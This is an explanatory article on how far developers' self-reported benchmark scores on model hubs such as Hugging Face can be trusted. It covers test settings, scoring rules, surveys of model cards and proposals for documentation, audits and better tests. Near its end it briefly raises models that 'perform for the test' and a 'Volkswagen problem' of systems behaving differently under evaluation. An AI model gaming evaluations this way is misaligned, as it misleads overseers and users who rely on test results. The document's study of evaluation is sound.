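# How reliable are the evaluation results that developers report on public model hubs?

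## How an evaluation score reaches a model hub

A model hub is a public website where developers upload AI models for others to download or use. The largest is Hugging Face, run by an American company of the same name. Each model's files are kept in a folder called a repository. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022, and the number was doubling about every 22 weeks. Many of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model independently of its developer.

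Few people can test every model before choosing one, so they look at scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark score. A model card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, training, test results and limits. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file named README.md that also serves as the model's front page, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists evaluation results among the things a card should contain. Hugging Face notes in its course for newcomers that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Liang and colleagues found cards in fewer than half of the repositories, though the models with cards drew 90.5% of the downloads.

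According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, the scores in a model card are "often created by the author". Scores that authors create for their own models are self-reported results. A third-party result is a score that someone other than the developer measures and publishes.

### Where model cards came from

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards after researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on some groups of people than on others. Users had discovered such faults only once the products were in use. The cards were to be one or two pages long, with nine sections running from the model's intended use to caveats, and to include test results for each relevant group, with confidence intervals where possible. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that the model wrongly detected smiles on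 older men far more often than on other people. They also wanted developers to use test data that outsiders could obtain. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommended third-party audits alongside it.

The cards of today's large language models are rather different, and mostly compare the model with its rivals. In the card for *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the Chinese developer Z.ai compares its model with seven others on 19 rows of tests, none of which breaks results down by group of people.

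### From test run to published number

In one of those 19 rows, Z.ai reports a score of 91.2 for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks how large the difference between their energies must be to tell them apart. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. People with a PhD in the relevant field reach 65%, according to *GPQA*, the documentation for the benchmark's implementation in Inspect Evals, the UK government's public collection. The best models now score well above that. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, at 96.5% on November 19, 2026.

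Even on GPQA Diamond, which is about as simple as modern benchmarks get, a score like 91.2 depends on many choices.

The developer first has to choose which version of the model to test. GLM-5.2-FP8 is a compressed form of GLM-5.2 that stores parameters in an 8-bit number format. The results column in its card is headed "GLM-5.2", and Z.ai does not state there which form it tested. For reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the developer also has to choose an effort level, which controls how much working the model does. OpenAI published scores at every effort level for the larger of the two open-weight models in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Without tools, that model scored 67.1% on GPQA Diamond at low effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high. All three scores are accurate for the same parameters, and the lowest and highest differ by about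 26 questions.

A score should also come with the version of the benchmark that was run. GPQA Diamond is a subset of a larger collection, and developers sometimes run only part of a test. On Humanity's Last Exam, another set of hard academic questions, Z.ai used only the text-only questions for its own model, while several rivals' scores in the same row come from the full set. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble.

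The prompt, the text that surrounds each question, comes next. It is normally supplied by an evaluation harness, the software that feeds a benchmark to a model and scores the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model tests, looked up how four public harnesses handle GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts.

| Harness | Instructions around the question | System message (standing instructions to the model) | Default temperature |
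|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0.0 for models reached over the internet |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Think step by step; put the answer letter on the last line in a set format | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq, openbench | Put the answer letter on the last line in a set format | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

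Changing the prompt and temperature made no clear difference when Epoch AI tested gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across the setups, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much.

Temperature, the last column of the table, is one of the sampling settings. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for each possible next token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, while at 1.0 it draws at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens before the draw. Z.ai used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. An outsider cannot always choose the same values. *PerfArena* (2026), a comparison of models on programming problems, was meant to use temperature 0 throughout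 but could do so for only two of the models. The Gemini and DeepSeek services ignored the requested temperature for the models tested, and OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default for their reasoning models.

Setting the maximum output length too low can drastically reduce a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing only the cap on tokens per answer. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024. At the low caps, the software cut answers off before the model had given a result. Unlike the 8-token score, the 256-token score looks plausible for a mediocre model. Reasoning models need far more tokens. Z.ai allowed 163,840 per answer, and Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 for a proper run of GPQA Diamond,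 which exceeds some hosting companies' limits.

Because sampling involves chance, a developer will usually put each question to the model several times, and must then decide how to combine the attempts. Suppose that a model gets a certain question right on 60% of tries, and that it has five tries. Average accuracy gives it 0.6 of a point, in expectation. Under majority vote it earns the whole point whenever at least three of the five answers are right, which happens with probability

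10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Under pass@5, which requires only one of the five answers to be right, the figure is 1 − (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.99. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as 60, 68 or 99, depending on the scoring rule. With four options, the wrong answers may be split, so two right answers can win the vote and the majority-vote score can be slightly higher than 68. Epoch AI notes that a developer could inflate a GPQA score by majority voting, though it saw no sign of this in the models it checked.

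According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the scores, while the default in Inspect Evals is four runs. Z.ai does not state how many runs it used for its score of 91.2%. A single pass over the 198 questions, or a single majority vote on each, could not produce that score, because 180 correct answers would make 90.9% and 181 would make 91.4%. Z.ai therefore presumably averaged over several passes.

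More attempts reduce the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which 198 questions are on the test. For a single pass, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2 percentage points at 91.2%. Gaps of a point or two between models on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Another choice is whether to give the model tools, such as web search or a calculator. Tools change what is being tested, though how much depends on the benchmark. In OpenAI's table, gpt-oss-120b at high effort scores 80.1% on GPQA Diamond without tools and 80.9% with them. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3 reports a larger difference on Humanity's Last Exam, 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them. Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, get their tools as part of a scaffold, the program that operates the model.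 Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The last step is to apply a scoring rule. Even a multiple-choice test needs code to find the chosen letter in a page of text. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text as the answer gave 90.37%, taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser pattern search gave 54.59%. On tests with free-form answers, a second language model often acts as judge, and the choice of judge can also change the score. Some questions never get an answer because a connection fails. In an experiment on hosting companies, Epoch AI retried these up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong. For its published scores, it normally repeats the run until no errors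 remain.

That experiment suggests that the system used to run a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI calls the choice of hosting company the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open-weight models. Verma cites a comparison by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy differed by 16.6 percentage points across five programs for running models, with the parameters and prompts unchanged.

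A developer can record all this, as Liquid AI does for its *GPQA Diamond* results. Its record lists a dated benchmark version, the full set of 198 questions, five attempts at each (990 answers per model), a temperature of 0.6 with no fixed random seed, average accuracy over all attempts, and the method for shuffling the four options. But no common rule requires this detail, so developers decide how much of it to publish with the final score. NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and it took comments on a first draft of voluntary guidance until the end of March 2026.

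### Where the number appears

Developers most often report a score in the free text of the model card, typically in a table with footnotes, as with GLM-5.2. They can also enter it as structured metadata, a few labelled lines that software can read. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* sets out a format that requires only the dataset, the task and the value. A note on the test setup is optional. The hub then displays the score on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard, with badges for some kinds of evidence.

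Large developers often publish a technical report as well, which has room for tables like OpenAI's, with a column for each effort level. A score can also appear in a leaderboard on another site. Each row of Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a benchmark the company has since archived, lists a model's rank, accuracy, cost and response time. Artificial Analysis, which also runs the test itself, ranks a model separately at each effort level, so GPT-6 Astra has entries at both 96.3% and 96.1%.

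Other companies then republish these scores. NVIDIA's model catalogue, for example, lists Moonshot's GPQA Diamond score of 93.5 for Kimi K3 as "partner-reported". Developers also copy each other's scores into their own comparison tables, and the tables do not always agree. GLM-5.2 has 91.2 on both Z.ai's card and Moonshot's, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has 93.6 on Z.ai's and 91.0 on Moonshot's. GLM-5.2 therefore trails Opus by 2.4 points on the first card and leads it by 0.2 on the second. Both Opus scores may be genuine results under different settings, but the two tables alone are not enough to tell.

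### Five meanings of "reliable"

Someone who asks whether the 91.2 is reliable could be asking any of five questions. It helps to separate them, because a score can be reliable in one sense but not in another.

1. Does the published number match the one that the test produced? Typing errors belong here, and so do scores that lose a footnote or end up beside the wrong model version on their way to another page.
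2. Can other people obtain it? A score is reproducible if others get the same result, within statistical error, when they run the same test under the stated settings.
3. Did the developer give the settings? Without them a failed attempt at reproduction proves little, since the outsider may simply have run a different test.
4. Does the number represent all the results that the developer had? A developer who tries ten prompts and publishes the best score can describe that one run completely and accurately. The same goes for a developer who runs 40 benchmarks and shows the 19 that came out well.
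5. Does the score measure ability or memory? GPQA Diamond's questions are public, and if they were in the training data (the usual term is contamination), the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Repeating the test will not reveal this, because the model will do just as well on the same questions for anyone who runs it.

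## Four views of what a self-reported score is worth

People who build, use or study AI models disagree about which of these five questions matters most, and so about how much weight a score like Z.ai's 91.2 deserves. Some trust open release to keep developers honest, since anyone with the parameters can rerun the test. Others want developers to document their scores better. A third group would wait until someone without a stake in the result has measured it. A fourth thinks the tests are too weak for reruns, documentation or independent measurement to settle much. Several people and organisations hold more than one of these views.

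### Open release

If Z.ai had made up its 91.2, a competitor could download GLM-5.2, put the same 198 questions to it and publish the discrepancy, and Z.ai could not prevent it. That gives Z.ai good reason to publish a true number. Outsiders can also test a closed model through the developer's paid service, but the developer can change or withdraw that model at any time, which it cannot do to a copy someone has already downloaded.

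Hardly anyone explicitly applies this argument to test scores. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI, comes fairly close. The signatories compare open-weight models with open-source software, where many outsiders look for faults and fix them, and warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They add that openness allows rigorous benchmarking, but give the point only half a sentence. The letter is about American policy on open models, and many of the signatories build such models, host them or supply chips for them.

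Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes the Olmo models, argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence instead of taking the developer's assurances. Ai2 thinks researchers need much more than the weights, so it also releases its training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Downloading the finished model and rerunning the benchmark would not have revealed this.

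Even an ordinary rerun of a benchmark requires more than the model's weights. NVIDIA, one of the letter's signatories, now publishes the exact prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules behind the scores of its Nemotron 3 models. But its card for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists six benchmarks that its public tools do not yet cover. For these, NVIDIA used either the benchmark's official code or internal scaffolding that it plans to release later. Outsiders who have the weights still cannot repeat the tests that used the internal scaffolding.

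The argument also depends on somebody rerunning the test. Someone probably will for a famous model, but this is less likely for the many other models on a hub.

### Better documentation

The EvalEval Coalition is the main proponent of the view that the reporting is at fault. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI host the coalition, according to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) call the inconsistent reporting "a coordination problem" in *Evaluation Cards*, the paper behind that project. Developers, leaderboards and benchmark papers use different formats and omit different details, so one careful developer cannot make its scores comparable with everyone else's.

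Their remedy is software that collects existing results into a single format and shows readers what is missing. One example is the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The record shows that this number is accuracy on the advanced questions in one of those tests, MATH-500, as listed in a collection from Artificial Analysis. Readers can therefore see that 0.994 is not a score on all of MATH.

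Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades and set no pass mark. They intend showing the gaps to be enough, at least at first. Earlier schemes asked evaluators to fill in more forms by hand, and few did.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) make a separate proposal with a similar name. They reviewed 68 papers and sorted the complaints about evaluation reports into three groups: outsiders cannot repeat the test, readers cannot find or understand the result, and people who doubt a claim have no good way to assess the risk or challenge the developer. The proposed card lists each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. When the researchers filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they could enter a metric for only five of the eleven capability benchmarks, and they left the space for safety tests empty.

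Beyond making gaps visible, Dhar and colleagues call for processes to enforce the format and for a named team at each developer to answer challenges on a published timetable. Dhar also co-authored *Evaluation Cards*, so the difference may be tactical.

Some of the same complaints come from inside the industry. In the talk *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation*, Chlebus (2026), an NVIDIA employee, describes hundreds of published scores for which developers rarely share the prompts, settings and scoring rules, and concludes that the scores are not comparable. Hugging Face complains in *Community Evals* (2026) that model cards, papers and evaluation platforms give different scores for the same model, much as Z.ai's and Moonshot's cards do for Claude Opus 4.8. It introduced a shared format partly for this reason, but concedes that the format will not stop anyone from training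 on the test.

A fuller form improves matters only if the person who fills it in tells the truth, so the remedy assumes that developers are mostly honest, though none of these authors says so. Reuel and colleagues record whether a score came from the developer or someone else, but they list as a limitation that this label is also self-reported.

### Independent measurement

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of the leading AI companies. Fortune (2026), reporting on its January launch, summed up the idea as not letting companies grade their own homework.

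*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons for distrusting self-assessment. The first is that close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts and explain away warnings, so even a sincere developer can miss faults that a newcomer would see. The second is a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release is also competing to release it quickly, and its safety staff may come under pressure to test less or approve sooner.

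Better documentation would solve neither problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone who reads only public material can rarely tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". They also expect an unverified market to reward the wrong companies, because a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less on making them true. An auditor should therefore be free to choose what to measure, instead of just confirming the tests the company selected.

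Supporters often point to older industries. An August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) notes that Boeing does not decide alone whether an aircraft is ready to fly, and that drug companies do not make the final judgment on their own trials. The piece backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent verification organisations. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, adds that people can accept the argument without believing AI is unusually dangerous. Whole industries developed to make electrical products safe, and the people in them were not pessimistic about electricity.

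These proposals address something different from a score on a hub. Brundage and colleagues write about safety and security claims by companies at or near the state of the art. They concentrate on models whose weights are not public, and say that only part of their proposal applies to open-weight models. The same conflict of interest applies to hub scores, since Z.ai gains customers if GLM-5.2 looks better than its rivals. The remedy fits less well, because much of the difficulty in auditing a closed model is getting access to it, and anyone can download GLM-5.2. But the developer of an open-weight model may still keep its training data and some of its test results private, and an investigator would need those to find out whether test questions had leaked into the training data or bad runs had gone unreported.

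Independence is also a matter of degree. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which would presumably welcome more auditing, and several leading developers have offered AVERI free use of their models. Brundage discloses both facts and says that no donor supplies most of the money. A company that sells its own leaderboard or testing service also has a reason to keep its customers happy.

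### Better tests

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks AI benchmarks are broken but can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He gives his reasons in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

Hardt concludes that the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of models, which other people can rely on, rather than the scores themselves. Statistical theory implies that researchers should keep test questions private, but publishing them online did not ruin the tests for about a decade. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, continued to identify better models under heavy competition. Researchers later built ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main models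 of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. If Hardt is right, a score of 91.2 means little on its own, and a buyer could only hope to learn from Z.ai's card which models GLM-5.2 beats.

Language models have since made the rankings less reliable too. One cause is that developers train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may rank higher because it trained on more text like the test. To offset this, Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model (training it a little further) on the same material before the test.

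Another cause is combining many tests into one ranking, which has the same problems as combining votes. A leaderboard might give a model one point for each rival it beats on each of three tests. If model A beats model B on two tests and loses to it on the third, A leads by two points to one. Then two weaker models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tests, but behind B and ahead of A on the third. A now has six points and B has seven, so B takes the lead although neither model's test scores have changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top of popular leaderboards in the same way. He also worries about how to grade models that are better than the people grading them. Using other models as judges is of limited help. When the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked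 answers would.

Later work takes up both of Hardt's main points. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats tests as voters and models as candidates, and describes training on a benchmark's own datasets as manipulating the vote. The developer in this analysis chooses only which datasets to train on and how heavily, and leaves the official test procedure unchanged, so a rerun would not expose the manipulation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds a practical weakness in Hardt's remedy. Many reasoning tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, have no official training set, and different choices of training data can give the same model quite different scores. The paper proposes a way to align models with the task without a separate training set.

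Rankings can also depend on the answer format a test requires. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its rankings of three models with those from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford University. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. On four benchmarks that compare a free-form answer with an exact label, it was 0.25, probably because HELM showed the models worked examples before the questions and the newer study did not. Three models are a very small sample, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Still, Hardt's reassuring result about rankings comes from image recognition and may not hold here.

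Jatin Ganhotra expresses a similar distrust in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), which traces the history of SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives a model a real bug report and grades the repair with the software project's own tests. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026. Some of the tests rejected correct repairs over details the task had never mentioned, and some of the problems had probably leaked into training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew that recommendation in July after finding about 30% of the public tasks broken.

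The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole test. This would be true even if the developer ran the benchmark perfectly and reported the result accurately.

Ganhotra's rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and what anyone did about leaks. They should also report a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its Expert-SWE (Internal) benchmark without disclosing how it built it, and outsiders can't check the number.

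### Where the views overlap

None of these authors defends a score given on its own in a model card, and none accuses developers of routinely inventing scores. Most want developers to publish at least their test settings, because auditors need them as much as hobbyists do.

The four views also overlap in their members and their proposals. Hugging Face and EleutherAI signed the letter on open weights and also host the EvalEval Coalition. Anka Reuel, the first author of *Evaluation Cards*, is a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, though Brundage and colleagues warn that co-authors need not agree with everything in it. Ganhotra's audit trail is a kind of documentation that covers the test instead of the run. Hardt's remedy requires someone to train each model further before testing it, which is far easier when the weights can be downloaded.

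So the disagreement is mostly about what to fix first, and what to believe until then. It turns on questions of fact.

### Six questions that divide them

If model cards and technical reports contain what an outsider needs to repeat a test, then open release already works much as its supporters hope, and new formats would add little. If they do not, the case for shared formats is stronger, provided that developers leave details out through haste or habit. A developer who omits a setting because it would embarrass the company will omit it from the new form too, so deliberate omissions would favour independent measurement instead.

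If other people can reproduce developers' scores, waiting for an independent measurement looks like excessive caution. If they can't, the direction of the errors matters. Errors in both directions would point to unrecorded settings and so to a need for better documentation, while errors that mostly favour the developer would support Brundage. Even errors that favour the developer may be unintentional. Chlebus describes an NVIDIA test in which computing jobs ran out of time and the next job retried the unfinished questions. Slow questions, often the hard ones, got two or three attempts while the others got one. Nobody had meant to favour the model, but two runs of it produced different scores.

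If the reported results are representative of what the developer found, supporters of better documentation have a fairly modest job. If developers report selectively, the case for independent testers is stronger, because those testers can choose the benchmarks themselves. Open release lets anyone run a benchmark that the developer skipped, but it doesn't reveal the runs that the developer discarded. Developers have room to choose what they report. Chlebus counted 82 benchmarks in the release of Qwen 3.5-122B and 15 in that of Gemma 4-31B, though these counts don't establish either company's motives.

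All the other checks on self-reported scores are worthwhile if the scores measure ability. If they don't, Hardt and Ganhotra have the stronger case, because an independent laboratory that reproduced an inflated score would only give it more authority. Whether scores measure ability may well vary by benchmark.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to safety claims. Regulators care less about GPQA than about whether a model will help someone make a weapon. If safety results have the same faults as ordinary scores, the argument for independent measurement becomes much stronger, because mistakes do more harm, and the argument for better tests also gains. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, object that oversight rests on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test", and would rather govern through inquiry. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026)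 describe a "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. If safety results turn out to be better or worse than ordinary scores, each view will need separate evidence about them, because the record on hubs will be a poor guide.

The last question is whether anyone can check scores at the scale of a hub. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Reruns can also take unexpectedly large amounts of processor time. In one of Chlebus's examples, two questions out of 2,158 stayed stuck for seven days because the model kept trying to search the web from a system with no search tool, wasting 580 hours of processor time. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks people underestimate how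 hard independent evaluation is. If checking becomes cheap, the case for both open release and independent measurement gets stronger. If it stays expensive, independent testers will have to concentrate on the most capable models, as Brundage and colleagues already propose. For other models, better documentation would be the main option more or less by default, because software can easily detect a missing temperature setting.

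## What model cards and technical reports leave out

Anyone who wants to repeat a developer's test needs the settings, and will probably look for them in the model card or technical report. Several research groups have counted what these documents contain. All of them found large gaps, but their figures are hard to combine because each group used its own sample and its own standard for a complete document.

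### How many cards include a score

Even the simplest count, the share of cards with any evaluation results, ranges from zero to more than 90%.

Liang and colleagues made the oldest count, using the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. They searched each card for keywords typical of the usual sections and found an evaluation section in 15.4% of the cards and a training section in 74.3%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had an evaluation section. Using topic analysis, the researchers found that only 26.9% of evaluation sections discussed results.

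Writing a model card can be quick. For the same project, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with a control group. However, if a developer never wrote down a test setting, only that developer can supply it.

More recent counts are higher. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) examined the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026 and 200 chosen at random from the next 4,900. They left out two models in each group that had no card. Of the remaining cards, 73% in the random group gave evaluation numbers, but only 49% in the top group did.

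The most popular models may do worse because software writes fewer of their cards. Hugging Face's training program can write a card when it finishes, including the training settings and a score. Half of the cards in the random group came from this template, against 16% in the top group, where many developers used their own formats. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with environmental impact. Few cards covered the subject, and automatic tools had written about 85% of the sections that did. These findings suggest that better tools could improve reporting, but also that a completed card is weak evidence of a careful developer.

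*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports the highest figure, with evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards for models of various types and sizes. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 52 different titles for evaluation sections, so a keyword search like the one from 2022 could easily have missed some.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's components, licences and documentation. The researchers used a public tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. On average, the files contained 19.5% of the model-card information that the tool's scoring method checks for. The field for evaluation metrics was empty in every file.

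That zero can't accurately describe the cards. The fields for intended use and training information were also empty in all 97,940 files, yet other researchers found training details in most cards. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The tool can also make cards seem more complete than they are. It filled in the description field for nearly every model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

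| Survey | Documents | Share with evaluation results | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | 15.4% (47% in the top 100) | Keywords that mark an evaluation section |
| Choi and colleagues, random group | 198 cards of fine-tuned models, October 2026 | 73% | Evaluation numbers |
| Choi and colleagues, top group | 98 cards of fine-tuned models, October 2026 | 49% | Evaluation numbers |
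| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied models | Over 90% | Evaluation metrics, in detail or in passing |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 generated files | 0% | A field named "metric" |

The samples differ too much for the table to show a trend. It does suggest that a reader who opens the card of a reasonably popular language model today has a fair chance of finding an evaluation result, though the card may not explain how the developer obtained it.

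### Scores without settings

Reuel and colleagues looked for the settings used in evaluations. By June 2026, their Evaluation Cards project had gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Its data on test runs come from a community repository with a shared format, which Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*.

The project's software sorts the results into records. Each record covers one model, one metric, and one benchmark or part of a benchmark. The software then flags any record that lacks a setting from a short list. For an ordinary test, the list contains only temperature and maximum output length. For a test of an agent, it also includes the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Let pop(f, r) equal 1 if record r has a value for setting f, and 0 if it does not. The flag is then

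G(r) = 1 − ∏ pop(f, r),

where the product covers every setting on the list. A record with a temperature but no maximum output length gets 1 − (1 × 0) = 1, which means a flag. Only a record with all the settings gets 0. The overall figure is the average of G across all records.

By this rule, 48,698 of 50,461 records (96.5%) lacked at least one setting. Records of agent tests never included the evaluation plan or the evaluation limits. Results for well-known models and benchmarks were also incomplete. At least one setting was missing from 202 of 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 4,975 of 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning.

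Flagging only records that lack both temperature and maximum output length, instead of any record with a single blank, would hardly change the result. Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of records and temperature from 93.9%. No more than 96.5% lacked one or the other, so at least 93.0% (95.6 + 93.9 − 96.5) must have lacked both. A record can pass the current rule without a prompt, a random seed or any information about hardware, so the remaining 3.5% are not necessarily repeatable either.

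A more serious doubt is that the settings may be missing only from the database, not from the developers' documents. The project collects results by converting the output of evaluation harnesses, copying leaderboards and accepting contributions, and information can get lost in the process. For example, Z.ai gives its temperature and output limit in the text of its GLM-5.2 card. If someone copied only the table of scores into a database, the record would have neither setting, and the software would flag it. People who saw the score on a leaderboard still wouldn't see the settings there, but the omission wouldn't be Z.ai's fault.

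The same doubt applies to the project's comparison of developers with third parties. The database had results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and developers 0.0%. The zero seems to reflect how the project obtained developers' scores more than what developers report, since Z.ai, NVIDIA and Liquid AI all publish settings for at least some of their tests. Developers may well still report fewer settings than third parties, who often use a harness that saves them automatically. Developers usually just publish their scores in a table.

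The 96.5% figure mainly describes results from third parties. On the project's live site in November 2026, Reuel and colleagues attributed 92% of records to third parties and 8% to developers. Of the GPT-5 results in the June analysis, 87% came from third parties. The missing settings are therefore largely a failing of leaderboards and independent testers. A reader who distrusts Z.ai's 91.2 may find that an outside measurement comes with even less explanation than Z.ai gave.

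The live site also had a lower overall figure, with 78% of records lacking a setting, most often output length (77%) or decoding (76%), the process of choosing each token, which temperature affects. The fall from 96.5% in about five months does not show that reporting improved, because the number of records also rose from 50,461 to 134,652. With the old records unchanged, the overall figure would fall to 78% if about two thirds of the new ones lacked a setting. The definition seems to have changed too. The site counts whether a record discloses "every setup item that applies", and refers to decoding instead of temperature. These changes in what the project collects and counts could account for the whole drop.

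### Who else has run the test

The database shows how rarely anyone repeats a measurement. Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a single source, usually a third party rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Coverage also varies greatly between benchmarks. For MMLU-Pro, 166 of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations, and only six had results from the developer alone. Outsiders repeat agent tests less often, possibly because they are expensive and difficult to set up. The database also has the fewest settings for these tests.

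The figures for results reported only by developers are probably too low for the hub as a whole. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is not a census and that it overrepresents the largest models. Their database covers 5,816 models, while Hugging Face has nearly three million public models by Erfan and colleagues' count. Leaderboards seldom test small, newly uploaded fine-tuned models. If such a model's card includes a score, the developer is almost certainly the only source.

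Large developers usually write a technical report as well, and some include third-party evaluations in it. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined how often this happens, using a random sample of 40 reports spread across the years 2020 to 2026. The sample was drawn from 64 suitable reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library. Eight of the 40 reports contained a third-party evaluation, including only four of the 26 from 2024 onwards.

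Developers also differ in how they obtain rival models' scores. In eight of the 40 reports, they reran all the rivals under one setup. Mistral AI did this for Mistral 7B, using its own evaluation pipeline for every model in the comparison. In another 22, developers took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, and most of these 22 mixed copied scores with scores from the developers' own tests. For most of the remaining ten, the coding does not show whether the scores were rerun or copied.

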